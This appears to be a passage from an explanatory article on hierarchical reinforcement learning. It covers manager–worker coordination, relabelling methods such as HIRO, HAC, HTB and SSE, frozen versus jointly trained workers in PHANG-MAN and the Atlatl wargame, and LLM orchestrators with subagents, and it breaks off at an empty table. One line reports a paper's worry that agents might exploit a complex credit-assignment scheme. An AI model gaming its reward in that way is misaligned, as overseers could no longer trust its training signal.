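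In a further test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. An existing algorithm for discovering options failed with the standard classifier but reliably solved the maze with either of the new methods. These results show that the cycle occurs in practice and can cause an algorithm to fail. But the classifier is stricter than the manager in the example, because it rules out a state completely, while a manager that sometimes chooses at random will still order A occasionally.

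One way to avoid lock-in is to have the manager choose subgoals at random for an initial period, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as common. Bagaria and colleagues instead give a bonus to states where the worker's chance of success is changing or where the agent has rarely tried the option. Srivastava and Jerath take nearly the opposite approach, with an extra reward that steers the manager toward subgoals whose results are predictable. Their manager would get more reward for sending a worker to a hallway junction that it reaches reliably than through a narrow doorway where it sometimes gets stuck. Their agent outperformed HIRO on simulated robot tasks, and they designed the reward so that it doesn't change which policy is best. A manager does need some predictability to learn anything about its orders, but the reward could still worsen lock-in during training, because the subgoals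 with the least predictable results are often the ones the worker has yet to master and needs to practice.

### When should the manager decide again?

Even when both levels are fully trained, they need a rule for when one order ends and the next begins. A fixed interval like HIRO's is simple and guarantees the manager a certain number of decisions. But if the interval is ten steps, a worker that needs twelve to reach its target gets a new order before it arrives, and one that arrives after four has nothing left to achieve for the remaining six.

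The length of the interval between the manager's decisions matters a great deal. Black describes an air-combat agent, PHANG-MAN, whose manager chooses among lower-level policies ten times a second while those policies act fifty times a second. The manager can therefore correct a bad choice after five steps. But if a manager decides too often, it loses much of the advantage of making fewer decisions, and it may change its orders before any of them has had time to work.

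The manager can instead wait for an event, such as the worker reaching its target, before making its next decision. Designers then don't have to guess how long a task should take, but a single stuck worker can delay that decision indefinitely. HAC combines the two approaches by ending an order when the worker reaches its target or runs out of attempts.

Black's hierarchy in Atlatl uses both methods, at different levels. At the bottom, each Operator controls one unit. A Manager sends up to three Operators to a 5×5 section of the board called an Objective Area, and decides again only when all of them are inside. Units that arrive early keep moving and fighting under the old order. An Operator also can't observe anything outside its Objective Area, such as an undefended city just beyond the edge. Only the Manager could send it there, and the Manager can't give a new order until the other units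 arrive.

Waiting becomes less practical as the group grows. If each of $n$ units arrives in time with probability $p$, independently of the others, they all arrive in time with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.9$, this gives

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^{27} \approx 0.06$$

To give 27 units the same chance as three, each unit would have to arrive in time with probability 0.988.

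Without a deadline, the delay grows more gradually. Suppose each unit that is still travelling has a 20% chance of arriving each turn. On average, a single unit takes five turns, the last of three takes about nine, and the last of 27 takes about 18. A group nine times larger therefore waits about twice as long, although it is also more likely to include a unit that can't get through at all.

Units in the same group often start close together and meet the same obstacles, so their arrivals aren't independent. If one arrives in time, the others probably will too, so the chance that all 27 do could be well above 6%. Assuming independence is reasonable for scattered units, but it probably exaggerates the problem for a compact group.

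A manager could avoid waiting by giving each unit a new order as soon as that unit arrives, but it would then be less able to coordinate them. Three units that attack together may defeat an enemy that would destroy them one at a time, so it can make sense to hold the first two back until the third arrives.

Waiting for events also makes learning harder. With a fixed interval, the worker's skill affects where an order leads but not how long it lasts. If the manager waits for arrival, the duration $\tau$ varies as well, and its probability depends on the worker:

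$$P(s_{t+\tau},\, \tau \mid s_t, g;\, \pi_w)$$

A game on the 10×10 boards that Black used to train Managers lasts up to 40 phases, which gives each blue unit up to 20 turns. In a full-length game, the Manager makes two decisions if the units need ten turns to carry out each order, and five if they need four. A manager training with unskilled workers would therefore have fewer decisions to learn from, and the result of each would be a poorer guide to how the same order will turn out once the workers have improved. Black's Managers avoided this because their scripted Operators didn't improve during training. Black reports that Rood, an earlier Atlatl researcher, blamed the failure of a learned hierarchy on workers that didn't respond predictably to the manager's orders.

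### Why a larger environment makes both problems worse

The worker's mistakes add up over longer routes. In the corridor, a worker that moves forward with probability 0.95 reaches a target ten squares away in ten steps 60% of the time. If the target is 40 squares away and the manager allows 40 steps, the worker succeeds only 13% of the time. If the probability improves to 0.97, the ten-step success rate rises to 74%, about 1.2 times its old value, while the 40-step rate rises to 30%, about 2.3 times its old value. The manager's old estimates are therefore proportionally less accurate for distant targets than for nearby ones.

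Successes are also rarer for distant targets. A worker that succeeds 60% of the time needs four attempts to have at least a 95% chance of one success, while a worker that succeeds 13% of the time needs 22. An unlucky run of failures is therefore more likely to lead the manager to avoid a distant target, and the worker may change again before it has made enough attempts to correct the mistake.

Kreidieh and colleagues found some evidence that better coordination matters more for harder targets. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped corridor, using a hierarchy whose manager was also trained to take the worker's reward into account. This hierarchy learned to reach a goal straight ahead about as quickly as a standard one, but learned to reach goals around the corner several hundred thousand steps sooner. In another task, where the robot collected apples and avoided bombs, training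 the manager this way also reduced how much the worker's behaviour changed from the manager's point of view. However, the corridor goals differed in both distance and the need to turn, and the corridor stayed the same size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger environment.

Larger wargames usually have more units. In Black's largest games, on a 20×20 board, each side has between nine and 27. The hierarchy divides them into groups of three, so no Manager has to wait for all of them. Each set of three Managers reports to a Commander, which assigns them a 10×10 section of the board called an Operating Area. The extra level keeps the groups small, but the Commander and its Managers then have to stay in step too.

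The Commander decides every 40 phases without waiting for its units, so each unit has 20 turns to carry out its order. An infantry unit needs at least 19 turns to cross the board, which leaves little time for anything else. A unit that starts on the far left needs at least ten turns to enter an Operating Area on the right. Until it gets there, its Manager has no real choice to make, because a fixed rule sends units outside the Operating Area to the nearest Objective Area within it.

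Long intervals also use up a lot of experience. One Commander order can cover 20 turns for nine units, or 180 unit actions. If a Commander stopped choosing a good order, as in the lock-in example, the 59,000 decisions needed to reverse that would take about 10.6 million unit actions, slightly more than each flat agent's entire training in Black's board-size experiment. This calculation illustrates the scale of the problem but doesn't describe Black's Commanders, which trained with scripted subordinates.

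As an environment grows, designers can keep the number of manager decisions per game from falling by making the games longer or the intervals between decisions shorter. Black's games lasted 80 phases on the 20×20 board, up from 40 on the 10×10 training boards. But with 40 phases between decisions, a Commander still makes only about two per game. It has to give its first order before any fighting, and it can correct that order only once, halfway through the game.

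## Can the manager learn from orders given to an earlier worker?

When a manager makes only two decisions per game, it needs to learn as much as it can from each one, including those from early in training. But an old record shows what an earlier worker did with an order, and the current worker might do something else. The usual remedy is relabelling, which replaces the order in an old record with one that fits the recorded result better. This requires no new games. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the replacement, and what the manager learns depends on the rule.

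### Finding an order that explains the worker's actions

In HIRO, Nachum and colleagues store the worker's states and actions alongside each of the manager's decisions. To correct an old decision, the program looks for the subgoal under which the current worker would most likely have taken the recorded actions. The worker explores by adding Gaussian noise to its chosen actions, so the log-probability of the recorded actions under a candidate subgoal $\tilde g$ is

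$$\log p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+c-1} \mid \tilde g) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \pi_w(s_i, \tilde g_i)\rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

Here $a_i$ is a recorded action, and $\pi_w(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action the current worker would choose in the same state, before any noise. As in HIRO's reward, $\tilde g_i$ changes at each step so that the target stays in the same place. The best candidate has the smallest sum of squared differences.

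HIRO can't check every possible subgoal, so it compares ten. One is the original order, another is the change of state the worker produced, and the other eight are random variations on that change.

Suppose a worker moves along a line and has three steps to carry out each order. Early in training, the manager ordered it to go from 0 to 6, but it took three steps of length 1 and ended up at 3. It has since improved, and each of its steps now covers a third of the remaining distance. The table shows the steps it would now choose at the recorded positions (0, 1 and 2) for four candidate targets.

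| Candidate target | Steps the current worker would choose | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the place reached) | 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.67, 1.33, 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 6 (the original order) | 2.00, 1.67, 1.33 | 1.56 |

A target of 4 fits best, so HIRO changes the record from "ordered to 6, reached 3" to "ordered to 4, reached 3" and leaves the reward unchanged. The new record is nearly right, since the current worker would reach 2.8 if ordered to 4. The old record had become misleading because an order to 6 would now take the worker to 4.2.

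Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original order and weighting each record by how much more or less likely its actions have become:

$$w = \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \frac{\pi_w^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)}{\pi_w^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)}$$

This is correct on average, but the ratios multiply over all $c$ steps, so a few records can dominate the rest. In the ten-step corridor, where training raised the worker's chance of a forward move from 0.90 to 0.95, a record of ten forward moves gets a weight of 1.72, while one with seven forward moves and three pauses gets 0.18. Nachum and colleagues found that the weights varied too much to be useful with a robot's continuous actions.

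They tested HIRO on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs, and its score is the number of apples minus the number of bombs. In Maze, it has to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Push, it must move a block aside without trapping itself, and in Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across. The table gives the score for Gather and the success rate for the other tasks, using the best policy from 10 million steps of training, averaged over ten runs.

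| Task | HIRO | HIRO, relabelling to roughly the place reached | Best of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 3.02 | 0.41 | 1.92 |
| Maze | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Push | 92% | 56% | 2% |
| Fall | 66% | 1% | 0% |

These were very strong results in 2018. The middle column tests the relabelling rule by keeping the rest of HIRO but replacing the old order with a random subgoal close to the change the worker produced. This assumes that the worker roughly did as it was told, which is often false early in training, and the agent did far worse than with full HIRO.

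HIRO did quite well without relabelling on the easier tasks, but relabelling gave it a clear advantage on Push and Fall. On Gather, a version with a pretrained frozen worker did better than HIRO. Since that version needs no relabelling, Nachum and colleagues took the result as a sign that their correction was still imperfect.

### Pretending that the worker is already perfect

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) train each manager as if the level below it were already optimal. Their algorithm, HAC, replaces the order in each record with the state that the worker reached, which they call a hindsight action. In the example on the line, HAC would record "ordered to 3, reached 3". The current worker would get only to 2.1 with that order, but a perfect worker would reach 3, so the record doesn't go out of date as the real worker improves.

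The manager gets a reward of −1 for each order that doesn't reach the task's goal and 0 for one that does, so it learns to reach the goal in as few orders as possible. Early in training, it might never reach the goal and would receive only −1s. HAC deals with this by adding hindsight goals, an extension of an earlier technique called Hindsight Experience Replay. If the goal is at 9 and the episode ends at 7, HAC copies the records with the goal changed to 7, and the last order then earns a 0. It does the same for the worker, so a failed attempt to reach 6 that ends at 3 is copied as a successful attempt to reach 3.

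Nachum and colleagues had less success with a similar idea, replacing the subgoals in the records of HIRO's worker with random ones. Learning sped up at first and then levelled off. They suspected that the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any possible subgoal, including many that its manager would never choose. HAC's substitutes may be more relevant because they are places that the agent actually reached.

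Hindsight actions also leave a serious gap, because they teach the manager nothing about orders beyond the worker's reach. If even a perfect worker could cover only 6 units in its three steps, every relabelled order would be a target within 6 units. The manager's neural network might then by accident give a high value to an order to go 20 units.

To prevent this, HAC tests 30% of the manager's orders by having the worker follow its policy without exploration noise. If the worker misses the subgoal, HAC records the original order with a reward of $-H$, where $H$ is the number of attempts allowed, and counts no later rewards. This is the lowest value HAC's networks can give, so the manager learns to rate impossible orders below possible ones.

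An order that a perfect worker could carry out, but the current one can't, has both kinds of record. If $H$ is 5, four hindsight records of −2 and one penalty of −5 average −2.6. Hindsight records usually outnumber penalties, so the manager's estimate stays closer to what a perfect worker would achieve. The manager is therefore less likely to abandon a good subgoal because of early failures, but it may also keep giving orders that the worker can't carry out yet.

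Levy and colleagues checked how much the testing matters in three-level agents. Without tests, managers learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in time, and the networks gave these subgoals high values. Penalising every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, also worked much worse, probably because it pushed managers toward nearby subgoals, which required longer sequences of orders.

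The main experiments compared agents with one, two and three levels. The tasks included a four-room grid, balancing a pendulum, controlling a robot arm, and moving an ant to a target in an open space or across four rooms. Agents with more levels did better on every task. The one-level agents also used hindsight goals, so those can't explain the difference. In the robot tasks, each upper level of the three-level agents allowed ten attempts per order, while the two-level agents generally allowed 20 to 30. With the extra level, every level therefore had a shorter sequence of decisions to learn.

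The two-level version of HAC also beat HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and the open-space ant task. But HIRO didn't use hindsight goals at either level, so the comparison doesn't show which way of relabelling the manager's orders is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the relabelling rules more directly, on a U-shaped ant maze with at least five training runs for each. HIRO's rule did better than HAC's, and the agent learned faster with either rule than with no relabelling. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses HAC's hindsight actions, hindsight goals and subgoal testing together in a different design, and reports that all three were effective.

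### When the route matters as well as the destination

Liu and Jing object that both HAC and HIRO lose information that a manager may need. As Levy and colleagues state, HAC's correction works only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the worker's path. This condition holds for HAC's rewards of −1 and 0, but many tasks also give rewards along the way.

In Liu and Jing's example, two workers reach the same place but earn total rewards of 1 and 10. HAC's relabelling changes nothing here because the destination was already the same, so the manager still averages the old worker's reward with the current worker's.

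HIRO handles this case better because it looks for an order that would lead the current worker to take the same actions and so earn roughly the same reward. But the manager then learns about a different order from the one it gave. On the line, the manager learns about ordering the worker to 4 but nothing directly about ordering it to 6. A neural network may generalise from one to the other, but no record shows whether its estimate for 6 is right.

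Liu and Jing examined 16 trained agents that used a version of HIRO's relabelling and found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training examples kept the original subgoal.

Their alternative, Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), uses the worker's individual steps, whose records stay accurate as it learns, to estimate the value of any chosen subgoal under the current worker. In slightly simplified notation, with $k$ steps left before the manager's next decision,

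$$Q_k(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}[r + V_{k-1}(s',g')] & k > 1 \\ \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V_c(s',\pi_m(s'))] & k = 1 \end{cases}$$

$$V_k(s,g) = Q_k(s,g,\pi_w(s,g))$$

The reward $r$ comes from the task, $s'$ is the next state, and $g'$ is the same target measured from $s'$. The worker continues with its order until no steps remain, and then the manager chooses a new one. $V_c$ is the value of an order at the moment the manager gives it.

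On the line, the recorded step from 0 to 1 can help evaluate the original order to go to 6. With three steps left, it gives $Q_3(0, 6, 1) = r + V_2(1, 5)$, since the target is 5 units away after the step. But the current worker would take a step of length 2, so the value of the order is $Q_3(0, 6, 2)$. To estimate this, the agent needs records of steps like the one the current worker would take, or it must rely on its network to generalise. Liu and Jing's proof that the method is valid therefore requires the stored experience to cover the actions that the current worker would choose.

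The estimate also has to account for the number of steps left in the current order. Suppose one order earns 1 point per step, and the manager always follows it with an order that earns nothing. The first order is worth 2 with two steps left and 1 with one step left, even if the state and the worker's action are the same. A network that doesn't receive the number of steps left as an input must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least half a point in one of them.

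A long chain of one-step estimates can accumulate errors, so HTB also trains on the sum of the recorded rewards up to the manager's next decision. The main experiments gave these sums 95% of the weight and the one-step estimates 5%. The sums still come from an earlier worker's actions, but HTB can correct them with HIRO's relabelling, fitted only to the part of the record it uses. HTB therefore supplements relabelling rather than fully replacing it.

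HTB also splits each estimate into a value for the subgoal, which all actions share, and an adjustment for each action, to help it learn about actions for which it has little data. Liu and Jing tested this by freezing trained agents and measuring what happened after actions whose results they had kept out of training. The shared value reduced the average error from 50.45 to 19.29 on one task and from 8.50 to 1.13 on another. However, more accurate values didn't consistently lead the agent to choose better subgoals.

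On Fall, HTB succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's version of HIRO. The difference was 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. On Push, HTB reached 14.0% and HIRO 0%, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Each result comes from only five training runs.

HIRO and HTB both score far below the 66% and 92% reported in the 2018 paper. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the older paper used the best policy found during training, while Liu and Jing used the final one. They also wrote a new implementation, which they don't present as an exact reproduction. Their results are evidence that HTB improves on HIRO in the same software, but not that it beats HIRO at its best. The agents couldn't observe the position of the movable block, which breaks an assumption of the proof.

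HTB was less successful in mazes with sparse rewards. In one, it succeeded 19.4% of the time, while a version trained only on summed rewards succeeded 35.0% of the time. In a harder maze, the rates were 10.4% and 14.8%. Results varied a lot between runs in both mazes.

Surprisingly, relabelling often did harm. On a sparse-reward version of Reacher, a simpler task in which the agent must reach a goal, turning relabelling off raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%. Of the 64 combinations of Reacher task and training settings that Liu and Jing tried, 60 had a higher average success rate without relabelling. On Fall, though, turning it off reduced HTB's success rate from 32.8% to 24.4%, and on Push from 14.0% to 0.8%. Other settings reversed the effect on these two tasks. An agent with a changing worker therefore doesn't always benefit from relabelling, even though the original records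 are out of date.

### Recording failures as failures

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, raise a different objection to hindsight at the manager's level. If an agent treats every place it reaches as the intended subgoal, the manager doesn't learn that its original order failed. It can then keep choosing subgoals the worker can't reach, wasting many decisions before the agent gets to the goal.

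The SSE method first lays a grid of points over the map. When the manager chooses a subgoal, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route through these points, and the worker follows it from one waypoint to the next. The order lasts until the worker reaches the subgoal or fails, with no fixed time limit, and a failure ends the whole episode.

Suppose the manager orders the robot to a spot 20 units away, and the robot reaches a waypoint at 12 but then gets stuck. SSE adds two records. The first is an order to 20 that earned nothing and ended the episode, even if the robot collected some reward on the way. The second is an order to 12 that earned whatever reward the robot had collected by then. SSE therefore still relabels in a limited way, but it gives no credit to the order that failed. If the robot had reached 20, the manager would have received the full reward and chosen its next subgoal.

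SSE also applies a discount factor of 0.4 between orders, so a reward of 5 is worth 5 to the manager if the first order earns it but only 0.8 if the third does. This encourages the manager to choose fewer, more distant subgoals, as long as the worker can reach them reliably.

Levy and colleagues found that penalising every miss made managers too cautious. SSE does penalise every miss, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the risk. To compensate, they use a separate exploration policy that chooses equally often between the final goal, the manager's current top choice and the least visited part of the map. They also make the planner less likely to choose routes through places with many failures. With their usual setting, the planner doubles the weight of a step into a waypoint where 40% of visits fail, and leaves the weight unchanged where 20% or fewer fail.

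The main tests covered nine tasks: five with an ant in a maze, two in which the ant also had to collect keys, and two with a robot arm. SSE did better overall than seven other methods, including HIRO. In the hardest key task, the ant had to collect two keys in order and then reach a goal. After about 3 million steps of training, it did this with just three orders, one for each key and one for the goal. When the experimenters replaced SSE's records with ordinary ones or with hindsight relabelling, the agent never learned the task.

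HIRO made little progress in these tests, but they were also harder for it than its original navigation tasks, which gave a reward at every step based on the distance to the target. These tests gave a reward only when the agent reached a key or a goal. Hwang and colleagues report that HIRO also failed to learn their versions of Push and Fall. SSE's closest competitors were two other methods that plan routes on a graph. In a maze with a narrow passage, SSE needed 432 episodes to reach a 60% success rate, one of these methods needed about 425, and the other about 726. In the task with a single key, SSE needed 1,658 episodes to reach 60%, and neither competitor reached it.

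However, SSE doesn't correct old failures when the worker improves. If an order failed early in training, its record stays in the buffer with a reward of zero even after the worker has learned to carry it out. The buffer can hold 2.5 million records, so the old failure could make the manager less likely to give that order for a long time. Random exploration reduces this risk by making it likely that the agent will try the order again and add a success, as does setting aside half of the buffer for successful attempts.

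### Larger maps and larger groups

None of these papers tests its method by enlarging a single environment while keeping everything else the same. Nachum and colleagues widened a standard maze but tested HIRO at only one size. Levy and colleagues varied the number of levels across different kinds of tasks. Liu and Jing used maps of fixed size.

Hwang and colleagues come closest, because their mazes range from 24×24 to 56×56 units. The largest has more than five times the area of the smallest and allows 2,000 steps per episode compared with 600. SSE learned both, which is encouraging, but the mazes also differ in layout and goal positions. Planning also takes more work in the larger maze, because SSE has to estimate the distance between every pair of grid points, and with a spacing of 2 units the number of points rises from 144 to 784.

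HIRO's relabelling may cope with a larger map because its subgoals are changes relative to the current position. In the ant tasks, each subgoal can specify a movement of up to 10 units along either axis, so the ten candidates cover the same range of movements in a maze of any size. But if designers respond to a larger map by making each subgoal last longer, a single candidate has to fit a longer sequence of actions, and it may not fit any part of it well.

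Adding more units would be a bigger change, because every robot test described here has a single worker controlling one ant, arm or pendulum. In Atlatl, a Manager can give the same order to three units. Applying HIRO's rule would mean finding one order that explains what all three did, which might not exist if two went east while the third fought its way west. The search would at least be easier in Atlatl, since the program could check all nine possible orders instead of sampling ten from a continuous range.

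A more basic problem is that HAC's correction can't handle rewards that depend on what happens along the way, as they do in Atlatl. Two groups can reach the same part of the board with scores 100 points apart because one lost an infantry unit and the other lost nothing. HAC also has to express the place the worker reached as an order, and three scattered units may not match any order the Manager could have given.

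SSE ends an episode after any failed order, and orders to a group would fail often. If nine units each had an independent 90% chance of arriving, an order requiring all nine to arrive would fail 61% of the time. Most training games would then end on the first order, so the agent would see little of the later fighting. A designer could let the game continue after a failure, but the manager would then need another way to learn which failures matter.

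Black's Managers needed none of these corrections, because they trained with scripted Operators.

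## Does it help to train one level at a time?

Freezing the worker while the manager learns also keeps the manager's records accurate. An order then has the same chance of success at the end of training as at the start, and the replay buffer stays as reliable as a flat agent's. If the manager observes the full state, its frozen workers are a fixed set of options, so the usual convergence guarantees apply again.

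### What each method holds still

Designers can pretrain the worker and then freeze it, script its behavior, or alternate which level trains. The table shows which changes remain in each case.

| Method | Do the results of the manager's orders change? | Does the mix of orders the worker practises change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training both levels at once | Throughout training | Throughout training |
| Pretraining the worker, then freezing it | No | No, because the designer sets the mix |
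| Scripting the worker | No | The worker doesn't practise |
| Alternating which level trains | Only after the worker's turn | Only after the manager's turn |

A pretrained worker practises before it has a manager, so its practice may not match the orders it later receives. If it divides its time evenly among nine orders and the manager ends up giving only one of them, eight-ninths of its practice will have gone to orders it never receives.

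A scripted worker, like the Operators Black used in Atlatl, needs no training, but someone has to write the script. It's fairly easy to write rules that move an infantry unit toward an area, and much harder to write rules that make a four-legged robot walk.

Training the levels in turn doesn't reduce the total amount of change, but it confines the change to known moments. Suppose the worker in the ten-square corridor improves during its own turn. The success rate of the manager's order stays at 35% while the manager trains, then is 60% when the manager's next turn begins. A designer can empty or relabel the manager's replay buffer at that point. When both levels train at once, the success rate rises by the same 25 percentage points gradually, so there is no obvious time to do this.

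Alternating can also get stuck. In the earlier example with subgoals A and B, if the manager prefers B, the worker practises B almost exclusively during its turn. B is then still the better choice when the manager trains again. Neither level can gain much by changing alone, although together they could do far better with A. A designer can avoid this by giving the worker a wider mix of orders during its turn, as in pretraining.

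### Choosing among pretrained pilots

An early success for frozen workers came in simulated air combat. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) built PHANG-MAN for a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and describe it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other, one on one. A plane damages its opponent by keeping it in a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away, and does more damage at closer range. A plane loses if its health reaches zero or it drops below 1,000 feet.

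PHANG-MAN's manager, the policy selector, chooses among three workers. The Control Zone worker tries to get behind the opponent and stay where the opponent can't shake it off. The other two are shooters, which attack from any direction, including head on. The Aggressive Shooter gets more reward for close shots, which do more damage but can leave it exposed. The Conservative Shooter gets the same reward at any distance within range, so it focuses on staying in a position to score. Pope and colleagues trained both shooters mostly from starts where one plane already had the other in its sights, and gave the planes ten times their normal health so that these exchanges lasted longer.

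They then froze the workers, saying they did so to keep non-stationary policies from complicating the selector's training. They also decided against alternating training between the two levels because the environment and task were already so complex. Each worker could fight a whole battle by itself, unlike HIRO's worker, which only pursues subgoals, so a competent worker was still in control even when the selector chose poorly.

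Even with the workers frozen, the selector's training conditions kept changing. It trained against itself and about thirty other opponents, and the mix shifted toward the hardest ones as its record against them changed. The frozen workers could also behave differently on different hardware. The same network's outputs differed by about 0.000001 between types of graphics card, and over a fight these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues reduced the problem by cutting extra decimal places from the inputs and actions during training.

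Each of the 13 versions of the agent fought 100 times against each of three opponents. The first version won 157 of its 300 fights and lost 105, a difference of 52. The version entered in the final event won 191 and lost 57, a difference of 134. If the fights are independent, this improvement of 82 has a standard error of about 20, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. However, the final version was chosen because it had the highest score, so luck probably contributed something.

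Differences ranged from 52 to 95 for versions with two workers and from 91 to 134 for versions with three. The third worker may have helped, but the later versions also had better-trained workers and different rewards. Pope and colleagues report that the selector won at least as often as the best single worker against every opponent, and considerably more often against many.

PHANG-MAN lost the final to an agent from Heron Systems, but it beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. A hierarchy with frozen workers can therefore perform very well on a hard task. Pope and colleagues didn't try training both levels together, so we can't tell from this result whether freezing was better.

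Freezing did have a practical advantage. A worker took up to a month to train, but a selector took no more than a week. The 13 versions used just four workers, at different stages of training, so Pope and colleagues could try a new selector without training its workers from scratch.

### Orchestrators and frozen subagents

Many language-model systems of 2025 and 2026 have a similar structure. A main model, often called the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and gives each to a subagent, usually another copy of a language model. The subagent might search the web or run code before it reports back. The orders and reports are text, and several subagents can work at once.

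*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers and systems up to May 2026. In these systems, an orchestrator creates subagents, assigns them tasks and uses their answers. Zhang finds that training only the orchestrator, while keeping the subagents frozen, is the most common approach and takes the least compute. Training them all together also improves the subagents, but it needs extra measures to keep the training stable.

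Giving each role its own learning signal is more flexible but takes more work. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) uses separate objectives for a main agent and its subagent. Because the main agent calls the subagent a different number of times in each attempt, the method also needs a way to form training batches of even size. Zhang places DEPART, which alternates between training a planner and an executor, in the same category.

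Zhang also considers frozen subagents the safest choice for credit assignment, since only the orchestrator learns from the outcome. It can still be hard to tell which of the orchestrator's decisions helped. If it creates a subagent, nobody observes what would have happened without one. Zhang counts 23 surveyed methods that assign credit to whole agents, eight that assign it to the orchestrator, and only two that assign it to individual messages.

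*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Puppeteer, a system close in design to PHANG-MAN. At each step, its orchestrator looks at the work so far and chooses which agent should act next. Each agent combines a language model with a way of working, such as planning or criticising, and sometimes a tool such as web search. Only the orchestrator is trained. Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for computation, and it can end the task early by choosing an agent called the Terminator. Puppeteer is therefore probably an exception to Zhang's finding that no surveyed method explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

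Dang and colleagues train Puppeteer with REINFORCE, not with the central critic that Zhang describes. A critic is a network that estimates the value of each choice. REINFORCE is simpler and adjusts every choice in an attempt according to the total reward, so a wasted step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Freezing the subagents doesn't prevent this.

The table gives Puppeteer's average scores, out of 1, on four sets of tasks covering mathematics, general knowledge, software and writing.

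| Agents available | Before training the orchestrator | After |
|---|---|---|
| A mix of large models | 0.689 | 0.773 |
| A mix of small models | 0.627 | 0.632 |
| One small model in every role | 0.507 | 0.615 |

With the mixed small models, training the orchestrator barely changed the average score, and scores fell on two of the four sets of tasks. Training helped most when one small model filled every role, but that system still scored lower after training than the mixed small models did without it, so the choice of workers mattered more here than what the orchestrator learned.

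The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, applies the approach on a much larger scale. The system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website. The orchestrator learns while the subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Moonshot chose this partly because joint training can be unstable and partly because the final answer is a poor guide to how well each subagent did. A subagent may make a mistake that the others correct, or do its job well in an attempt that fails for another reason.

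Moonshot does change its subagents during training, though. To save computation, it first trains the orchestrator with small subagents and then switches to larger ones. After the switch, the same instruction can lead to a different result, as it can when the levels take turns training.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

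The first part of the reward is for creating subagents, the second is for subtasks they finish, and the third is for the quality of the final result. Without the first part, the orchestrator may end up doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. This is much like a manager giving up on a good subgoal, since an orchestrator that never delegates can't learn to delegate well. The second part discourages it from creating subagents with nothing useful to do. The weights on these two parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, so the orchestrator's reward changes even while its workers stay fixed.

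On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm answered 78.4% of questions correctly and a single K2.5 agent answered 60.6%. But the single agent reached 74.9% when it could discard old material from its memory, so much of the swarm's advantage may come from dividing up the reading. On WideSearch, another search test, the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. These results support using subagents, but they don't include a comparison of frozen and trained subagents.

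Other recent systems freeze subagents too. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor over frozen subagents and also tests training both. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) uses a subagent whose policy doesn't use language. A small network first learns to translate the subagent's internal representations for a language model, which is kept frozen during this stage to protect its language skills. The language model and the translator then train together, while the subagent stays frozen throughout.

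### Training both levels together

*WideSeek-R1* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a lead agent and its subagents together. Both roles use the same small, 4-billion-parameter language model, and every agent in an attempt receives the same learning signal, based mainly on whether the final answer is correct. The paper's reason for using one shared signal is that agents might exploit a more complicated way of assigning credit.

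The trained system scored 40.0% on WideSearch, where each question asks for a table of facts and the score reflects how accurate and complete the entries are. The same system without training scored 31.2%, and a trained single agent scored 28.1%. The trained system kept improving as the number of subagents grew to ten, the largest number tested, while the untrained system's performance began to fall at ten, perhaps because the lead agent couldn't reconcile the subagents' conflicting reports.

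The experimenters then used the trained model in only one role and the untrained model in the other. Both combinations did better than the fully untrained system and improved the accuracy of individual entries by similar amounts, but trained subagents helped more than a trained lead agent with getting entire rows right. Using the trained model in both roles worked best, and the paper concludes that joint training is necessary. But this test swaps the models only after training. It shows that trained subagents are valuable, but training the roles separately might have produced similar ones.

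In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison. They started with a single model that had already learned from examples how to delegate, and continued its training in different ways with the same data. Their own method, LEAD-RL, trains both the main agent and its subagents but adjusts the credit that each subagent receives. The table shows the results on BrowseComp. The number of steps is the main agent's own steps plus, each time it delegates, the steps of the slowest subagent.

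| Training | Correct answers | Steps per question | Harmful subagent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
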